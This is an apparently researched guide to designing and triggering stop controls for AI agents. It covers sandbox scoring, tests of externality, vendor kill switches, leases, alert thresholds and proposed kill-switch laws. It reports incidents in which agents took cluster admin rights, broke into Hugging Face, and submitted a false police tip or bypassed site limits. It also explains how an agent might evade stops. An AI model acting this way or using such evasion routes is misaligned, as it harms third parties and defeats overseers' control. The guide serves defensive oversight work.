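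A second score, from 0 to 3, measures how finely the operator can adjust each control. An on/off switch scores 1, a list of permitted items scores 2, and rules that examine the content of each request score 3.

Consider a hypothetical sandbox that runs an agent in a microVM with its own disk. The settings direct web traffic through a filtering proxy, but programs can ignore them. The microVM also contains a working access key. The guide's tables give these scores:

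| Layer | Control in the example | Strength | Fineness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute isolation | MicroVM | 4 | 1 |
| Resource limits | Fixed processor, memory and disk allocation | 4 | 2 |
| Filesystem | Separate disk with no host files | 4 | 1 |
| Network | Proxy that programs can ignore | 1 | 2 |
| Credentials | Working key visible to the agent | 0 | 0 |
| Actions | List of blocked commands | 1 | 2 |
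| Records | Log of every command and tool call | 2 | 2 |

The strength scores form a "fingerprint" of 4/4/4/1/0/1/2. Their average of about 2.3 hides the main problem. According to TechRadar, the taxonomy counts data theft as addressed only if the filesystem, network and credential layers all score at least 2. This sandbox fails on two of the three, despite its strong virtual machine. If the operator used the host's kernel to force traffic through the proxy and kept the key outside the sandbox, those two scores would rise to 3 and 4.

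The score describes the type of control, not whether it works. On paper, the sealed network in Anthropic's evaluations might have earned a 3 or 4, but it deserved a 0 because the internet was open. The guide therefore labels the evidence behind each score, from hands-on testing down to inference from sources such as marketing pages. According to the guide, a score based only on documents or source code is preliminary and doesn't replace a security audit. The project has scored 26 products, and TechRadar's columnist notes that nearly all the scores come from documentation.

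A fingerprint also doesn't show whether layers share a weakness. Two layers can each score 4 even if one administrator's account controls both. When an operator combines products, the taxonomy takes the highest score at each layer, but that score doesn't show whether the products work safely together. TechRadar's columnist points out that the taxonomy also doesn't measure how quickly an alert reaches a person or what happens after containment fails. The project supplies a probe for testing a real sandbox, and an operator should run it alongside an outside observer before relying on the score.

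## Placing the stop controls outside the evaluated system

An agent that can switch off a stop control, block its commands or take over the account that issues them can keep running despite attempts to stop it. Running the control on a separate machine doesn't prevent this if the agent can write to that machine, so designers need a definition of "outside" that they can check.

### Five tests of externality

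The nesting rule leads to five tests of whether a stop is external. An operator can run each one as a drill before launch:

1. The stop needs no cooperation from the agent or the harness. Replace the agent with a program that ignores every request to exit, freeze the harness, and order a stop. The program should still end.
2. The stop has its own identities. Try every credential in the evaluated cluster against the stop service. None should be able to cancel a stop, extend a run or change who may order one.
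3. The order travels over its own network path. Cut or flood the evaluated cluster's network, then send the order.
4. The settings and logs are beyond the agent's reach. Sign in to the cluster as an administrator and try to edit them.
5. The stop works after the cluster is compromised. Give a red team full control of the cluster and time to prepare, then order a stop.

A stop that passes the fifth drill has probably passed the others too, but the simpler drills cost less and show what to fix.

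The familiar method of stopping an agent through its own cluster fails most of these tests. Suppose an engineer signs in through the cluster's login system and asks its scheduler to delete the agent's job. That request depends on the same accounts and network as the agent's work, and the scheduler is part of the system under test. Some of OpenAI's agents gained cluster administrator rights in July 2026, and an agent with those rights might be able to lock the engineer out or restart the job.

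No stop control can be completely separate from the agent's environment, because it has to connect to that environment to end anything. The connection should accept only a few commands, such as stop, pause and renew. The controller should treat any data it receives back as potentially hostile.

### What each stop point ends

An operator can cut an agent off at several points, from the model it queries to the electricity its machine uses. A cut at each point stops some activity immediately but leaves other activity running.

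| Stop point | What ends at once | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Inference gateway | New output from the model | Scripts already running, and agents that use a model elsewhere |
| Network edge | Traffic across the edge | Computation and messages behind the edge, and jobs already started outside it |
| Credential issuer | New logins and renewals | Access with tokens already issued, and anything that needs no login |
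| Workload scheduler | New and replacement workloads | Running workloads, until something terminates them |
| Hypervisor | All computation in the virtual machine | Other machines, and jobs the agent started elsewhere |
| Power | All computation on the physical machine | Everything on other machines |

An agent might start a script that copies 10 gigabytes of data to an outside server over a 100-megabit-per-second connection. The copy would take about 13 minutes and wouldn't need the model. If the operator cut off the model at the start, the agent could make no further decisions, but all the data would still leave. Cutting the connection at the network edge or freezing the virtual machine would stop the copy. If the agent had also started a helper on a second virtual machine, freezing the first would leave the helper running.

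Some stop points might stop less than operators expect. A new firewall rule often leaves existing connections open, so the operator has to close those too. Many services check a token's signature without asking the issuer whether the token is still valid, so a stolen token can work until it expires. The single-use placeholders in Microsoft's design leave much less room for misuse than a token that lasts all day.

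The hypervisor can freeze a virtual machine even if the agent has full privileges inside it. That control fails the fifth test if the agent has reached the host. Switching off the power would still work if the switch is on a management network the host can't reach. But a power cut erases the machine's memory, which investigators may need, and stops other customers' work on the same hardware. Companies that rent machines from a cloud provider usually can't cut the power themselves.

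### OpenAI's Control Room

In November 2026 OpenAI announced a central service for tracking and stopping the models on its research infrastructure. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that connects every research workload that draws output from a model, including training, evaluation and data processing. It acts at the inference gateway. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* and Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, set out the steps:

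1. Before a job starts, its code requests a job ID from Control Room. If the job involves a model acting as an agent, OpenAI also requires an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe enough to run.
2. The job sends its ID with every request to an inference engine, which runs the model.
3. The engine asks Control Room whether that job may continue.
4. To end the job, a researcher or a monitoring system tells Control Room to stop that ID. The engines then refuse its requests.

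OpenAI built the stop into the inference engines rather than the code of each research job because, as Raj explains, research code is decentralised and changes often, while the engines have a small number of uniform code paths. The choice also satisfies the first test of externality for model output, because a job that keeps running after the order to stop gets no more output than one that stops.

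According to OpenAI, no further progress is possible more than 35 seconds after Control Room receives an order. OpenAI attributes the delay to caching, or keeping a recent answer for reuse. A busy service would need caching to limit the number of checks it handles. Suppose 2,000 job-engine pairs each produce 50 requests a second. Checking every request would require 100,000 checks a second. If each engine reuses a "yes" for 30 seconds, the service handles only about 67 checks a second.

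The drawback is that an engine with a recent "yes" continues to serve a stopped job until that permission expires. If stop orders arrive at random moments, a single engine in this example continues for 15 seconds on average. A job that uses many engines can get output until the last permission expires, so its delay will usually be close to the maximum. To shorten the delay, the controller could notify the engines as soon as a job ends, with expiry as a fallback if the notice doesn't arrive. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

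The 35 seconds exclude the time it takes to notice a problem and decide to act. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that in August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing and expected staff to pause the activity if they could not rule out a false positive within another 30. If both steps took the full time, the 35 seconds would be about 1% of the total delay. A monitor can now send the order directly to Control Room, which could remove much of the wait.

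The figure also doesn't cover work the job has already started. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the research process may keep running after it loses access to the model. "No further progress" is therefore accurate for the model's reasoning but too strong for a script like the one copying 10 gigabytes. CIOL adds that OpenAI hasn't published independent tests of the system's speed or said how many false alarms led to a stop.

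If Control Room fails or an attacker disables it, the engines deny every request until it recovers. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this fail-closed rule already applied to research on frontier models at the time of the announcement, and that OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days. Control Room does not cover the systems that serve OpenAI's customers, which have their own means of taking a model down.

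This design's effectiveness against a capable agent depends on two conditions. The job ID has to be tied to the job that presents it, because otherwise a stopped agent could continue under a new ID or another job's. The engines also have to be outside the evaluated system, because an agent that controlled an engine could make it skip the check. The Insider reports that OpenAI constantly checks for models running outside Control Room, which should help with the second condition.

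### CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch and NVIDIA's Sentry

CrowdStrike launched its AI Kill Switch on 3 November 2026, for companies that run agents in their ordinary business. According to CrowdStrike, the switch stops the agent, prevents it from restarting on chosen machines, and cuts off its access to the customer's network. An authorised administrator gives the order, and the system records it.

At launch the switch did less than this list suggests. CrowdStrike's announcement describes stopping an agent "where it runs", but lists the stop as working first at the gateway and "soon" on the endpoint, the computer that runs the agent. EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) reports that the switch could block access to models through an AI gateway, while controls for endpoints, cloud systems, identities, applications and browsers were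 still in development. CrowdStrike (2026) presents control over model access as a foundation for broader containment. Customers should therefore test which of the three effects work on their own systems.

An endpoint control would fill the largest gap because it could end scripts that no longer need the model. CrowdStrike (2026) called the endpoint the control point for agent security when it introduced the wider product in September. But an endpoint sensor, like any monitor on the agent's own machine, is harder to keep outside the evaluated system than a gateway. The two controls would work better together because the sensor could end local processes and the gateway could still act if the sensor failed.

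NVIDIA's Sentry, announced in September 2026, instead runs on a BlueField-4 data processing unit, a separate processor that handles a server's network traffic. According to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA*, Sentry examines communication between agents, models and outside services, and can block it. NVIDIA intends it to keep working even if an agent escapes its sandbox or takes over the host. That would meet the fifth test for compromise of the host if nobody on the host can change Sentry's settings.

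NVIDIA claims that Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds, Lacsina (2026) reports in *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue*. That figure is the time Sentry takes to respond once it has recognised a violation, and the quarantine mainly affects communication. OpenAI's figure for Control Room is the time an order takes to reach every engine serving a job. The two figures therefore don't show that Sentry is thousands of times faster than Control Room.

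| | OpenAI's Control Room | CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch | NVIDIA's Sentry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it acts | Inference engines | AI gateway, with endpoint control planned | Separate network processor |
| What it ends | Model output for one job | The agent's access to models, with wider effects planned or partly available | The agent's communication |
| Reported speed | At most 35 seconds after the order | None in the launch announcement | Milliseconds after a violation |
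| What can continue | The job's own processes | Local processes, and models reached by another route | Computation on the host |

Sentry's effectiveness depends on the rules it enforces, and Republic World's *OpenShell And Sentry Watchdog* notes that companies have to write those rules themselves. Business Today's *Nvidia launches Open Agent Safety Platform to keep AI agents within boundaries* reports that Sentry checks an agent's requests, the responses and the agent's identity. A harmful request that looks like ordinary work could therefore pass. Sentry accompanies OpenShell, which can run on other companies' processors, but Sentry itself needs NVIDIA's BlueField-4 hardware.

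Other vendors sell finer controls. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* lists a product from Straiker that can suspend one agent or remove its access to particular tools, and one from JetStream Security that can disable an agent without interrupting other AI work. These controls help only if the operator knows which agent to stop. Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga told Cybernews that the hard part is identifying the agent, acting in time, and proving afterwards what it did.

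### Leases and watchdog timers

All three products depend on an order or a decision to block something. An operator can instead make stopping the default by giving each run a lease, a permission that expires unless an outside controller renews it. The run then ends if the controller refuses to renew the lease, crashes or loses its connection, so an attacker can't keep the run going by blocking the controller's messages.

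If a lease lasts *L* seconds and termination takes at most *D* seconds, all activity covered by the lease ends within *L* + *D* seconds of the last renewal. Control Room's cached permissions work much like short leases on model output, since an engine can use a cached answer only for a limited time.

Suppose a hypervisor enforces a 60-second lease, the controller renews it every 20 seconds, and shutting down the virtual machine takes up to 10 seconds. If the controller loses contact just after a renewal, the machine stops within 70 seconds. On the same 100-megabit connection, an agent could send about 875 megabytes in that time.

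A deliberate stop can take almost as long if the operator only withholds the next renewal. The order may come at any point in the 20 seconds after the last renewal, so the machine could take 50 to 70 seconds to shut down after the order. The operator should also send a direct stop order. If that direct order gets through, the run ends in about 10 seconds, and if it doesn't, the lease still expires.

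As with launch permits, a machine outside the agent's control has to enforce the expiry. It should use its own clock, which the agent can't reset. Each renewal should carry a signature, the identity of the run and a serial number, so that nobody can forge a renewal, use it for another run or replay an old one.

A watchdog timer provides a similar guarantee in hardware. It counts down and restarts the machine or cuts its power when the count runs out. Normally, software on the machine resets the timer regularly to show that it hasn't crashed. For an incident stop, the reset signal needs to come from the outside controller, because an agent controlling the machine could otherwise keep resetting the timer. The timer should also leave the machine off, since a restart might bring the agent back.

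### The cost of false stops

When the controller fails, expiring leases stop good runs as well as bad ones. In the example, every lease has at least 40 seconds left when an outage begins, so a shorter outage stops no runs. An outage of more than 60 seconds stops all of them.

Suppose the controller fails for 10 minutes while 1,200 runs are active, each saving its progress every two hours. On average, each run loses an hour of work and waits about nine minutes, so together they lose nearly 1,400 hours of running time. Such an outage once a month would be expensive and would give staff a reason to bypass the controller.

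The operator could extend the lease to 15 minutes. All 1,200 runs would then survive the outage, but an agent that the controller couldn't reach could continue for 910 seconds instead of 70 and send more than 11 gigabytes.

Freezing the virtual machines at expiry is usually better. A frozen machine keeps its memory and can resume where it left off, which cuts the loss in the example to about 180 hours. Some runs would still fail because outside services had closed their connections. An operator can also set the lease length according to risk, with a short lease for a hacking evaluation and a longer one for a job that only sorts documents.

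Backup controllers make outages rarer. With three controllers, the operator can require signatures from two for each renewal. One can then fail without stopping any runs, and an attacker who takes over only one can't keep a run going. If each controller is down 0.1% of the time and their failures are independent, renewals would be unavailable for about a minute and a half a year, compared with almost nine hours for a single controller. A faulty update installed on all three at once would remove that benefit, so the operator should update them one at a time.

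Ordinary control systems can fail for tens of minutes. In July 2025, a faulty code change reached an OpenAI control plane that mainly managed low-priority work. According to OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025), the control plane also managed some models serving customers. One model's success rate fell for about 20 minutes, and ChatGPT's search function had high error rates for about 35. The control plane was not a stop system, but a similar failure in a fail-closed controller would have outlasted even a 15-minute lease. The incident also shows why an operator needs an accurate list of everything that depends on the controller.

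The harm from a false stop depends heavily on what it interrupts. Control Room covers only research, so a false stop there mostly delays experiments. A company using CrowdStrike's switch might interrupt an agent halfway through processing payments or updating customer records. Before connecting such an agent, the company should check that stopping it halfway won't leave the work damaged.

### The stop system as a target

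Someone might attack the stop controller to keep a run going or to end legitimate runs. The fail-closed rule, which stops runs when the controller fails, removes most of the benefit of disabling it to protect a run. But the rule also lets anyone who can crash the controller halt all the work that depends on it. This tradeoff is usually acceptable for a research laboratory. A hospital whose agents monitor urgent test results would need a manual way to continue the work after a stop.

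A stop controller needs connections to many machines, which makes it valuable to an intruder. The best protection is to limit what it can do. If it can only stop, pause and renew workloads, an intruder who takes it over can cause an outage but can't use it to take control of the machines. The controller therefore shouldn't double as a general administration tool that can run any command on every machine, even if that would be convenient.

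Operators can limit misuse further by dividing the permissions. Many people can have the right to stop one job, because a mistaken stop does little damage. Stopping everything, changing the settings or allowing a job to restart can require a second person. An agent should have none of these rights over other workloads, because a hijacked agent could use them to halt the systems that monitor it.

The controller should send a record of every order, renewal and change of settings to an outside log that it can't edit, as *Airlock*'s supervisor does. A burst of stops should alert staff but shouldn't trigger an automatic limit on further stops, because an operator may need to stop hundreds of agents within a minute during a real incident.

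Using one supplier for everything brings back the problem of common-cause failure. Hardwareluxx observes that NVIDIA provides both the hardware that runs the agents and the hardware that monitors them. Sentry's separate processor protects against a compromised host, but a flaw in software or management tools that the processor and host share could still defeat both. An operator who relies on Sentry could add a stop point from a different supplier, such as a power switch on a separate management network.

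### Agents on machines the operator doesn't control

Every stop point described so far assumes that the operator controls the model, the network or the machine. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* argues that mandatory kill switches are futile, partly because most don't affect models people run on their own computers. This is a strong objection to a law meant to make every AI system stoppable, but a much weaker one to a laboratory's controls on its own tests, because the laboratory owns the machines and can keep the model's files off any others.

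The main limit of the inference gateway is that closing it would not stop an agent that had obtained a second model on outside hardware. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), researchers do not yet know whether humans could stop a system designed to evade them. The external stop therefore also depends on egress rules that keep the agent from reaching outside hardware.

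KILLBENCH tests a different approach, stopping an agent without access to its host. For example, the owner of a website under attack by somebody else's agent can block the agent's requests or change what it reads, but can't freeze its machine or close its inference gateway. Any method that uses text to persuade the agent to stop fails the first test of externality, because it works only if the agent responds as intended. Such a method could still help an outsider who has no better option, but an operator with access to the host shouldn't depend on it.

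## Who or what triggers a stop

A stop control does nothing until a person or program orders a stop. The time *T* from an agent's first harmful act to confirmed inactivity therefore includes more than the seconds vendors advertise. It includes the detection delay, from the harmful act to an alert; the decision delay, from the alert to the order; and the execution delay, from the order to its full effect.

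### Where the time goes

Detection was the slowest step in several incidents in 2026. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026), the police say Anthropic reported that the tip was submitted on 18 July and that it discovered the submission 72 days later, on 28 September. Anthropic then stopped the testing process, and it told the police on 7 October.

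Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* explains that the model's instructions barred steps such as logging in or sharing personal information, but did not mention submitting forms. A monitor that checked only for broken rules would have flagged nothing. Anthropic judged in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that this and similar cases had minimal real-world impact. The police had filtered out the tip as spam, but they still called the delay "unacceptable."

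| Incident | Detection delay | Decision and execution |
|---|---|---|
| False police tip | 72 days | Testing process stopped after the discovery |
| Anthropic's hacking evaluations, earliest case disclosed in July | Roughly three months | All hacking evaluations stopped the same day |
| Fourth case from those evaluations | At least six months | Too late, because the run had ended |
| AISI's hacking evaluation | Three days | All runs ended within an hour of the alert |

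In July, Anthropic disclosed cases that it had found in a review begun on 23 July, and it dates the earliest of them to April. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic found the transcripts containing the fourth case in August, while gathering material for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. Those runs involved at most a day or two of active work, so a faster stop control would have made no difference, and stopping the evaluations in July could only prevent further cases.

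Better monitoring can shorten the detection delay. OpenAI says its current monitor, which reads models' reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI made this estimate after it knew what the monitor needed to catch, so the monitor may be less effective against something new.

### OpenAI's escalation rules

After July 2026, OpenAI connected these monitors to a system that notifies security and research staff. Its rules set a 30-minute target for notifying staff and a 30-minute limit for clearing an alert or pausing the activity. For the most severe alerts, such as a violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff at any hour, and they can end the experiment immediately. If nobody answers the page within a short time, the evaluation should end automatically, though OpenAI was still building this feature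 when it published the rules.

On 27 June, on-call staff let a run continue after an alert. Under the new duty to pause, they would need strong evidence that the alert was false to do so. The automatic ending is just as important, because without it an agent can keep running while the person on call is asleep.

The first 30 minutes begin when the activity surfaces, which may be long after it happened. The rules therefore limit the decision delay but only part of the detection delay. Over the 100-megabit connection in the earlier examples, an agent could send about 45 gigabytes during the two 30-minute periods, so some signals should trigger a stop automatically.

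The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) reports that OpenAI's eventual goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems, though people still made the decision in early September. Control Room, announced in November, lets a monitoring system trigger a stop directly. Outsiders have had little opportunity to check how well the alerts work. Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026) reports that OpenAI's letter to two members of Congress did not include a log of the July hack, and that one of them, Greg Casar, criticised the omission.

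### Signals and severity levels

A severity level links a kind of signal to a response in advance, so responders don't have to decide on a policy during an incident. OpenAI is developing such levels for signs of misalignment. Its examples include attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, and getting past another organisation's security controls.

The table shows one possible scheme. The pairings are illustrative and are not OpenAI's.

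| Response | Example signals | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the run automatically | The agent uses a decoy credential, reaches the internet from a sealed environment or tries to change the stop controls | Legitimate work should almost never do this, and serious harm could follow within seconds |
| Pause the run and page someone | Isolated runs exchange messages, a boundary rule keeps changing, or outbound traffic rises sharply | There may be an innocent cause, but the harm could grow while someone looks for it |
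| Call a person while the run continues | The agent keeps meeting refusals, its reasoning is ambiguous, or it approaches its spending limit | Ordinary work often produces these signals, and the boundaries are still holding |

The right level also depends on the task. An agent in a hacking evaluation is expected to scan for open ports, but the same scan would be alarming from an agent that sorts invoices.

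An automatic response should normally affect only the run that triggered it. Otherwise, an attacker could halt every agent in the company by planting instructions on a web page that lead one agent to open a decoy file. If several runs trigger the same alarm, responders should consider stopping every run that shares a service with them.

Some actions should be checked before they happen. Search Engine Journal reports that, in a separate evaluation, Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission of a form but submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page. A gate that held every submission to a government website for approval would have caught both this kind of mistake and the police tip. Such submissions are probably rare enough for a person to review each one carefully.

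### A threshold for stopping

A simple calculation can help decide how strong a signal must be to justify a stop. Let *p* be the probability that an alert reflects a real incident, *H* the further harm that stopping now would prevent, and *C* the cost of stopping a harmless run. Stopping is the better choice when

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

*H* leaves out harm that has already happened, because stopping can't undo it.

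Suppose a laboratory would lose $20,000 by ending a harmless evaluation, while a real incident would cause $2 million of harm over the next hour if it were not stopped. Stopping has the lower expected loss when the probability of a real incident is above 20,000 / 2,020,000, or about 1%. The laboratory should therefore stop even if 98 out of 100 such alerts are false.

The monitor's false alarm rate strongly affects whether an alert's *p* reaches 1%. Suppose one run in 10,000 involves a real incident, and the monitor catches 90% of real incidents but also flags 0.5% of harmless runs. Over 10,000 runs, it would average 0.9 true alerts and 50 false ones, so *p* is about 1.8%. Stopping after every alert would cost about $1 million and prevent $1.8 million of harm. If the monitor flagged 1% of harmless runs instead, *p* would fall to 0.9%, and stopping after every alert would cost slightly more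 than it saved.

The threshold for a pause is lower than for a permanent stop because the laboratory can resume the run. If freezing the virtual machines for half an hour costs $1,000, the threshold is 0.05%, so an alert with a 0.5% chance of being real would justify a pause but not a permanent stop. A pause is usually also the better first response to an alert above 1%, if it halts the harm completely and investigators can then tell whether the incident is real.

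By the same figures, it is cheaper to pause before investigating. If the harm accumulates steadily and *p* is 1.8%, leaving the run active for a 30-minute investigation costs an average of $18,000, while pausing it costs $1,000. OpenAI's rule requires a pause only at the end of those 30 minutes, though its responders can act sooner. Waiting may make sense if a pause is expensive, as it might be for a training run on thousands of processors.

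Nobody knows *H* precisely. The $2 million might be an average of a 90% chance of $100,000 and a 10% chance of $19.1 million. A responder who considered only the likelier outcome would set the threshold for a permanent stop at about 17% instead of 1%, and would let far too many runs continue. Irreversible harm strengthens the case for a pause, because the laboratory can restart a frozen machine but can't recall a stolen database. During a pause, investigators can learn more before choosing whether to resume the run or stop it permanently.

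A pause has to cover everything the agent is doing, including its jobs on other machines. Sometimes removing a single capability is enough, and is less disruptive than a pause. Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic extended its cutoff of live internet access to all its internal evaluations after discovering the cases it disclosed in October. This removed the route to real websites, but offline testing could continue.

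### Who may order a stop

The organisation running an agent bears most of the losses from a false stop, while other people may suffer much of the harm if the agent isn't stopped when it should be. The organisation may therefore set its threshold for ordering a stop too high, even if it acts in good faith. Giving several parties the right to order a stop reduces this problem, but they need different powers because they learn different things at different times.

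The operator's on-call staff can act fastest, so each of them should be able to pause a run without asking permission. The security team should also be able to stop an experiment even if the researchers who own it object. OpenAI plans to specify which teams must take part in a response and who decides on pausing or ending activity, isolating systems, notifying affected parties and restoring service.

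An outside evaluator can stop runs on its own machines, as AISI did in July. If the runs are on the developer's machines, the evaluator may only be able to ask the developer to stop them. A contract could let the evaluator order a temporary pause, and the developer would then have to explain any decision to resume. This would give the evaluator real influence without letting it end months of work on its own.

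A government can force an unwilling company to stop, but it usually learns about an incident late. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that on 9 October Trump administration officials said they were now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties and address security incidents. This requirement could help outsiders protect themselves, but it is not a power to order a shutdown.

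### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two members of the US House of Representatives, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, proposed such a power on 23 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in (Reuters, *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*, 2026).

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to stop a model's output, cut off particular users and shut the model down. The bill would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a covered model and offer it to others. A covered model is one that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop.

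The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would first have to determine that one of these incidents had occurred:

- someone or something interfered with a lawful shutdown order
- a model's unintended conduct killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in damage
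- a model hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a model pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The bill excludes incidents during red-teaming or other structured testing. This could exclude an event like the one that prompted the bill, because OpenAI's agents were taking part in an evaluation when they broke into Hugging Face. The government could argue that the test ended once the agents left their controlled environment, but the bill is unclear on this point. The main model involved was also for internal use only, while the bill focuses on models that companies offer to others.

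The emergency power would also be slow. A company would have up to 15 days after learning of an incident to report it, and the Secretary could issue an order only after deciding that an incident had occurred. The power might help against a company that kept a dangerous model running, but it couldn't replace an operator's own triggers.

### Other proposals and the European power

The AI Emergency Button Act, sponsored by Republican senator John Kennedy, would also require a shutdown mechanism, but companies would decide when to use it. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy tried on 16 September to pass the bill through a fast-track procedure that a single senator can block. Rand Paul objected and proposed a committee to study the risks. Kennedy replied that another study could cause more delay.

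Republican Tom Kean Jr introduced a House bill of the same name on 24 September, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*. Giving companies control over the stop reduces the risk of political misuse, but it leaves the decision to the party that bears the losses from a false stop.

None of these bills seemed close to becoming law in the autumn. The Next Web reported in early September that the AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee. On 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that senators might not even introduce a bipartisan safety bill before the November election. ITPro wrote that a signed law could be months away. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

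The European Commission already has a related power. The Next Web reports that since 2 August 2026, Article 93 of the EU's AI Act has let the Commission require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model from the EU market. Nobody outside the Commission knows whether it has used this power, because the EU's AI Office does not publish that information. It is also unclear whether the Act covers a model that a company uses internally but has never placed on the market.

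### Objections about disruption and misuse

A shutdown could harm people who had nothing to do with the incident. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that losing a model could disrupt business operations overnight, especially if officials acted too aggressively or without clear standards.

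A complete shutdown of a widely used model is harder to justify than a narrower measure that would prevent the same harm. If the shutdown would cost users $100 million and prevent $1 billion of harm, it makes sense only when the probability of a real incident exceeds about 9%. If suspending the accounts involved would prevent the same harm at a cost of $10,000, the threshold falls to about 0.001%. Officials should therefore start with the narrowest measure that would work. The AI Kill Switch Act partly reflects this principle by having the Secretary consider slower service, restricted capabilities and backup systems, as well as the risk to critical infrastructure.

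*Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, a TechRadar column by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, argues that companies run so many connected models and services that a general shutdown could do more damage than the original incident. It recommends revoking one agent's credentials and access instead. The column adds that emergency shutdown powers would not have prevented Anthropic's evaluation incidents, which is right, since nobody knew about those incidents while they were happening. But AISI's stop did end unsanctioned activity after an alert, and an operator may need a broad stop when it can't yet tell which agents are involved.

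Many companies also lack the targeted controls the column recommends. ITPro reports that in a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, 79% said their organisation had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security advises companies to list the models they depend on and prepare fallback plans, which would make a shutdown less disruptive, whoever ordered it.

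Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point objects that AI runs on phones, laptops and many networks, so officials would have to find every copy before they could turn it off. This defeats the idea of a switch for all AI, but it matters less for the AI Kill Switch Act, which mainly concerns companies that provide models as a service and can refuse requests centrally. According to TechRadar, the UK government rejected a kill-switch amendment partly because other countries could continue to build and misuse models. A domestic shutdown power could still stop a domestic company's model from causing further harm.

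A government could also misuse the power to punish a company or help its competitors. The AI Kill Switch Act makes this a serious concern because its definition of a loss of control covers any unintended goal and doesn't require actual harm. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order. The Secretary would then have five days to decide, and the order would remain in force during that time. A company that ignored the order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day.

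The bill provides some protection against misuse. Orders must be proportionate, the Secretary must explain them to Congress, and companies can ask a federal appeals court to review them. But the court has no deadline, and a company could lose many customers before it ruled. The power would be harder to misuse if the bill required evidence of serious or imminent harm and made each order expire unless a court extended it. The government could still act in an emergency.

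## The order of an incident stop

An incident stop involves several controls, and using them in the wrong order can undo part of the work. If responders shut down an agent's container before blocking replacements, the scheduler may start a new one. If they revoke every credential at once, they may lock themselves out of the systems they need to search.

### A default sequence

The nine steps below combine the stop points and boundaries described earlier with common incident practice. The order is a proposed default, and no single source sets it out.

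1. Fix the scope and time. Responders list the runs, accounts and shared services to stop, record the time of the order and suspend the automatic deletion of logs.
2. Block new launches and retries, so that nothing replaces the workloads that later steps end.
3. Refuse model requests, so that the agents can make no further decisions.
4. Close egress from the agents' environments and from every shared service they can reach, and cut the connections already open.
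5. Revoke the agents' credentials and any tokens derived from them, so that copies stop working wherever they are.
6. Freeze the virtual machines and take a snapshot of each one's memory and disk as evidence.
7. Terminate the frozen machines, so that nobody can resume them.
8. Remove residue, which is anything an agent left behind that could let it or another agent resume, such as accounts, files or scheduled jobs.
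9. Notify the people and organisations that the agents affected, so that they can protect themselves.

The steps are numbered more by dependency than by start time. Several can start in the same second, and some notices should go out long before responders finish removing residue.

| Step | What it depends on | Harm if too early | Harm if too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope and time | A list of runs that the agents can't edit | A hasty list may miss a helper agent | Every later control waits for its target |
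| Launches and retries | Control-plane authority that the agents lack | Harmless jobs wait, and responders' own tools may not start | Replacements appear as responders end workloads |
| Model requests | A gateway outside the evaluated system | An agent may leave a task half finished | Agents can react to the other steps |
| Egress | A map of indirect routes and a separate path for logs | Logs and responders' connections may fail | Data leaves and outside actions continue |
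| Credentials | A record of derived tokens and separate accounts for responders | Responders lose access they need | Anyone with a copy can keep using it |
| Freeze and snapshot | A trustworthy host and protected storage | The scheduler may replace a machine that stops responding | Running programs overwrite or delete evidence |
| Termination | A finished snapshot or a decision to skip it | The contents of memory disappear | Someone may resume a machine by mistake |
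| Residue | Copies of the evidence and access to each place the agents wrote | Investigators lose evidence | Another agent may find it and resume |
| Notification | A first list of affected systems and a channel the agents can't read | Wrong details may mislead the recipients | Owners can't protect themselves, and their logs expire |

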